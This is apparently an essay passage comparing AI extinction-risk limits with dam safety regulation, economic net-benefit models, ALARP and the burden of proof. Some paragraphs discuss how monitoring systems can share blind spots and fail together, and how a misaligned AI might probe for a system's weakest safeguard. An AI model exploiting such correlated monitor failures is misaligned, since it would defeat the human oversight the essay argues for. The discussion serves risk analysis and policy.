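Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach more cautious results with a similar model. Assuming a 3% discount rate and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, they find that society should accept a 45% chance of extinction under log utility, 0.28% if risk aversion is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. They warn that the risk-aversion value that describes how people spread consumption over time may not describe how willing humanity is to risk extinction.

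Growiec and Prettner's low figures also depend on a very high value of life. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. When risk aversion is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If their model used six, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

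Other economists question what such models measure and assume. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls them indispensable but objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones's work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

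### Counting only the people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures benefits in years of life instead of money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured aging and kept death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. For a chance x of immediate extinction, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if

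$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is typically no more than a few years, though longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

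This result depends on how many deaths superintelligence would prevent. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would quickly end almost all those deaths, then by a rough calculation, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

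In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, most people's actual preferences, and consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The surgery comparison is weak on this point because a patient can refuse an operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone.

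### How much should society spend on safety?

A net-benefit test can also help set a safety budget for AI that companies are going to build anyway. The March 2025 draft of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person.

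Jones's main example has a 1% chance of extinction within about a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If people give equal weight to today's population and a future generation of the same size, the best amount rises to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions and no weight on future people, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

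The main recommendation is hard to reconcile with the draft's numbers. Spending 15.8% of US output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The mismatch probably arises because the model weighs ten years of spending against one year's lost consumption.

This problem doesn't affect the simpler argument for spending more. A program that cost 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. It would be worth the money if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. It is hard to know whether it would, because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

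### What makes dam limits workable

A risk limit for dams applies to a particular reservoir. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone with enough computing power can run it too. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether a limit applied to each model, each company or the whole industry.

Whether a limit applies to each developer or to all of them together matters even more for AI than for dams. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested letting each leading company incur an existential risk of, for example, 1% a month, or about 11% a year. If five companies each reached that limit and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 45% a year. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover all developers together, and someone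 has to divide the allowance among them.

Dam engineers also know the main ways that dams fail, though new designs can still surprise them. At Teton, the designers dug deep trenches in the rock and filled them with soil that water could wash away. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the trenches looked so much like a type it had often built that nobody immediately saw the danger. A new way of training AI could also look familiar enough to hide a danger. Experts in a young field can make large errors even about effects they have studied closely. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15.

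Human attackers look for the weakest point in a system's defenses, and a misaligned AI might too, whereas floods and earthquakes aren't aimed at a dam's weakest point. Suppose a model could help someone make a weapon in ten ways, and its developer blocks nine. The risk would fall by 90% if people picked a method at random, but a determined attacker would keep trying until they found the one that still worked.

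Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 10% of an AI's dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions will get past both. If the systems run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the full 10% could get past both. Different companies' models may share flaws too, because the companies use similar data and training methods. Treating these failures as independent in an event tree would make the total risk look far too low.

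Past failures are too rare to help much in estimating the risk. Even Reclamation's dams had only one failure in 10,300 combined years of operation. It would take about 30,000 years without an AI catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of one was below 1 in 10,000. Smaller incidents, such as failures of misuse filters, could provide evidence much sooner, but only about the early steps in the chain of events leading to a catastrophe.

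The terrain below a dam limits how many people its failure can kill. Some AI dangers also have a rough maximum death toll, which makes a numerical limit easier to interpret. The biosecurity specialists surveyed in 2025 expected sufficiently capable AI to add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That increase is 12,000 times Reclamation's floor. But even the 0.3% chance they gave without such AI is 3,000 times the floor, so a limit on AI would have to exclude this baseline risk and count only what AI adds, as the dam limits count only incremental risk.

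A dam's owner can also reduce the dam's risk by acting alone. When the Corps lowers a reservoir, no competitor puts the town below back in danger, but if an AI company stops work, its rivals may continue. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A company could therefore fear a catastrophe and still take more risk than the public would want.

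A company can withdraw an AI model from customers within hours, whereas the Corps may need more than a decade to repair a dam. But the company can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen, and competition may leave little time for safety research.

Gan models this problem with a monthly risk ceiling and a maximum delay of 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leading company stopped improving its models. In the example, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Fixing that would take all the company's computing power for at least 17 of the 30 months available for development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. One plan that could meet both would still leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% if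 development continued at full speed.

### Two less familiar dam rules

The Bureau of Reclamation does not use its risk chart to judge danger during construction. For a few months, part of a dam may be lower than usual, its spillway blocked and its instruments disconnected. Such risks may be impractical to express as yearly probabilities. Reclamation also calls many of them "voluntary", meaning that the agency could choose another method or schedule, or give up some stored water until the work is finished, although the people downstream have not agreed to the risk.

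Reclamation must therefore look for a safer way to build even when the estimated risk is low. Its teams use risk estimates mainly to compare options, for example when deciding which months to avoid because floods are likely.

A second rule covers changes made for reasons other than safety. Reclamation wants these changes to be "risk-neutral", meaning they should not appreciably increase the total risk from the dam or from Reclamation's whole inventory of dams. The dam's risk should normally be below the guidelines already, so an owner can't satisfy the rule by keeping an excessive risk unchanged. Managers may still accept some added risk after weighing it against the benefits.

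Reclamation wrote both rules for dams, so applying them to AI is an inference from its reasoning. Training a new model resembles construction in that the developer is changing the system, the safeguards may be unfinished, and the developer can choose a slower schedule. Under the construction rule, the developer would have to adopt any practicable safer method for a dangerous experiment, even if it estimated that the risk was below a limit. The comparison is imperfect, because dam construction ends, while AI companies begin work on the next model as soon as they finish the last.

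Risk neutrality would require a developer to offset the danger from a more capable model with stronger safeguards. The baseline is hard to choose, because small increases can accumulate if a developer compares each model only with the one before. Twenty releases that each added a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 would together add 1 in 5,000, twice the dam guidelines' limit on risk to an individual.

As an exception, Reclamation may take over a dangerous dam if refusing would leave the public at greater risk, for example because the current owner can't maintain it. An AI company could similarly argue that a less careful rival will build the same model anyway. But taking over a dam doesn't create another dangerous dam, whereas a new AI model usually adds to the danger from rivals' models. The company would therefore have to show that building its model lowered the total risk.

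### Limits, net benefits or both

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects safety thresholds for dams, bridges, aircraft and other technologies, and argues that many people accept a far higher chance of human extinction than engineers allow for a single death. A risk limit protects people who never agreed to the risk. It also doesn't require putting a price on humanity's future or predicting how much AI will speed up growth.

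However, a limit doesn't account for what people lose when they forgo a technology. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, waiting a year to avoid that risk could lead to 62 million deaths. Zamalloa-Chion replies that humanity faces no looming existential threat that only superintelligence could stop. This is a good answer if the aim is to preserve humanity, but it doesn't address the loss to people dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure.

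A net-benefit test at least takes those patients into account, and it can compare different lengths of delay. But its result depends on assumptions that nobody can test. Changing the value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's model raises the acceptable risk more than fiftyfold. A developer could choose whichever defensible assumptions favored its next release. Large profits for a company's owners could also offset a risk to people who would benefit little.

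The method is more useful for choosing among safeguards than for deciding how much extinction risk to allow. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. It would prevent 80 expected deaths a year, a benefit valued at $1.04 billion, so it would just pass. Nobody could measure such a small reduction, but by this calculation even expensive precautions need only a tiny effect to be worthwhile.

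The two methods can also work in sequence, with a limit first and ALARP applied to risks below it. ALARP would require far more spending on AI than on dams. With each death valued at $13 million, a disproportion ratio of 10 would justify spending at most about $130,000 a year to protect lives at a dam just under the limit on annualized life loss. For an AI system with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone, the same ratio would justify about $1 trillion a year. Setting the limit at exactly the right level would then matter less than making developers take the further precautions that ALARP requires.

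Britain already regulates nuclear power in a similar way. Behrens and Özcan report that its regulator relies less on numerical thresholds than on safety cases, in which operators must show that they have met the ALARP test.

The combination doesn't avoid the dispute over AI's benefits, though. If a precaution causes a year's delay, a developer may count any delayed cures and economic growth as part of the sacrifice under ALARP, and estimates of those differ enormously. The limit has a similar weakness if it allows exceptions for special benefits, as the Corps' regulation does, because almost any developer of advanced AI could claim that its model would bring such benefits to society.

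### Who should estimate the risk, and who should have to prove it?

An AI company has a financial interest in a low estimate of its own model's risk, so the AI Futures Project would have outside assessors make the estimate. The assessors would need access to the models, the safeguards and the company's internal evidence, and the freedom to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

Assessors would also have to say exactly what they were estimating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability of extinction can mislead unless it comes with a time period, assumptions about how people will use the AI, the evidence behind it, and a definition of the outcome. If one assessor gave 1% for a single model over a year and another gave 10% for all AI over a century, their estimates might be consistent.

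The burden of proof could matter more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and credible estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,600, as in the forecasting tournament. Because the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, the developer can't go ahead if it has to prove that the risk is below the limit, but it can if the government has to prove that the risk is above it.

Following British safety law and the usual practice in nuclear power and aviation would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about its model and chose to create the risk. But no developer could now prove that its chance of causing extinction was below 1 in a million, so a strict version of this rule would in effect ban any model that might plausibly cause extinction. To avoid both a ban and a limit with no effect, a regulator could require the developer to prove claims that people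 can test, such as that outsiders can't steal the model, that its safeguards withstand skilled attackers, and that the developer can shut it down.
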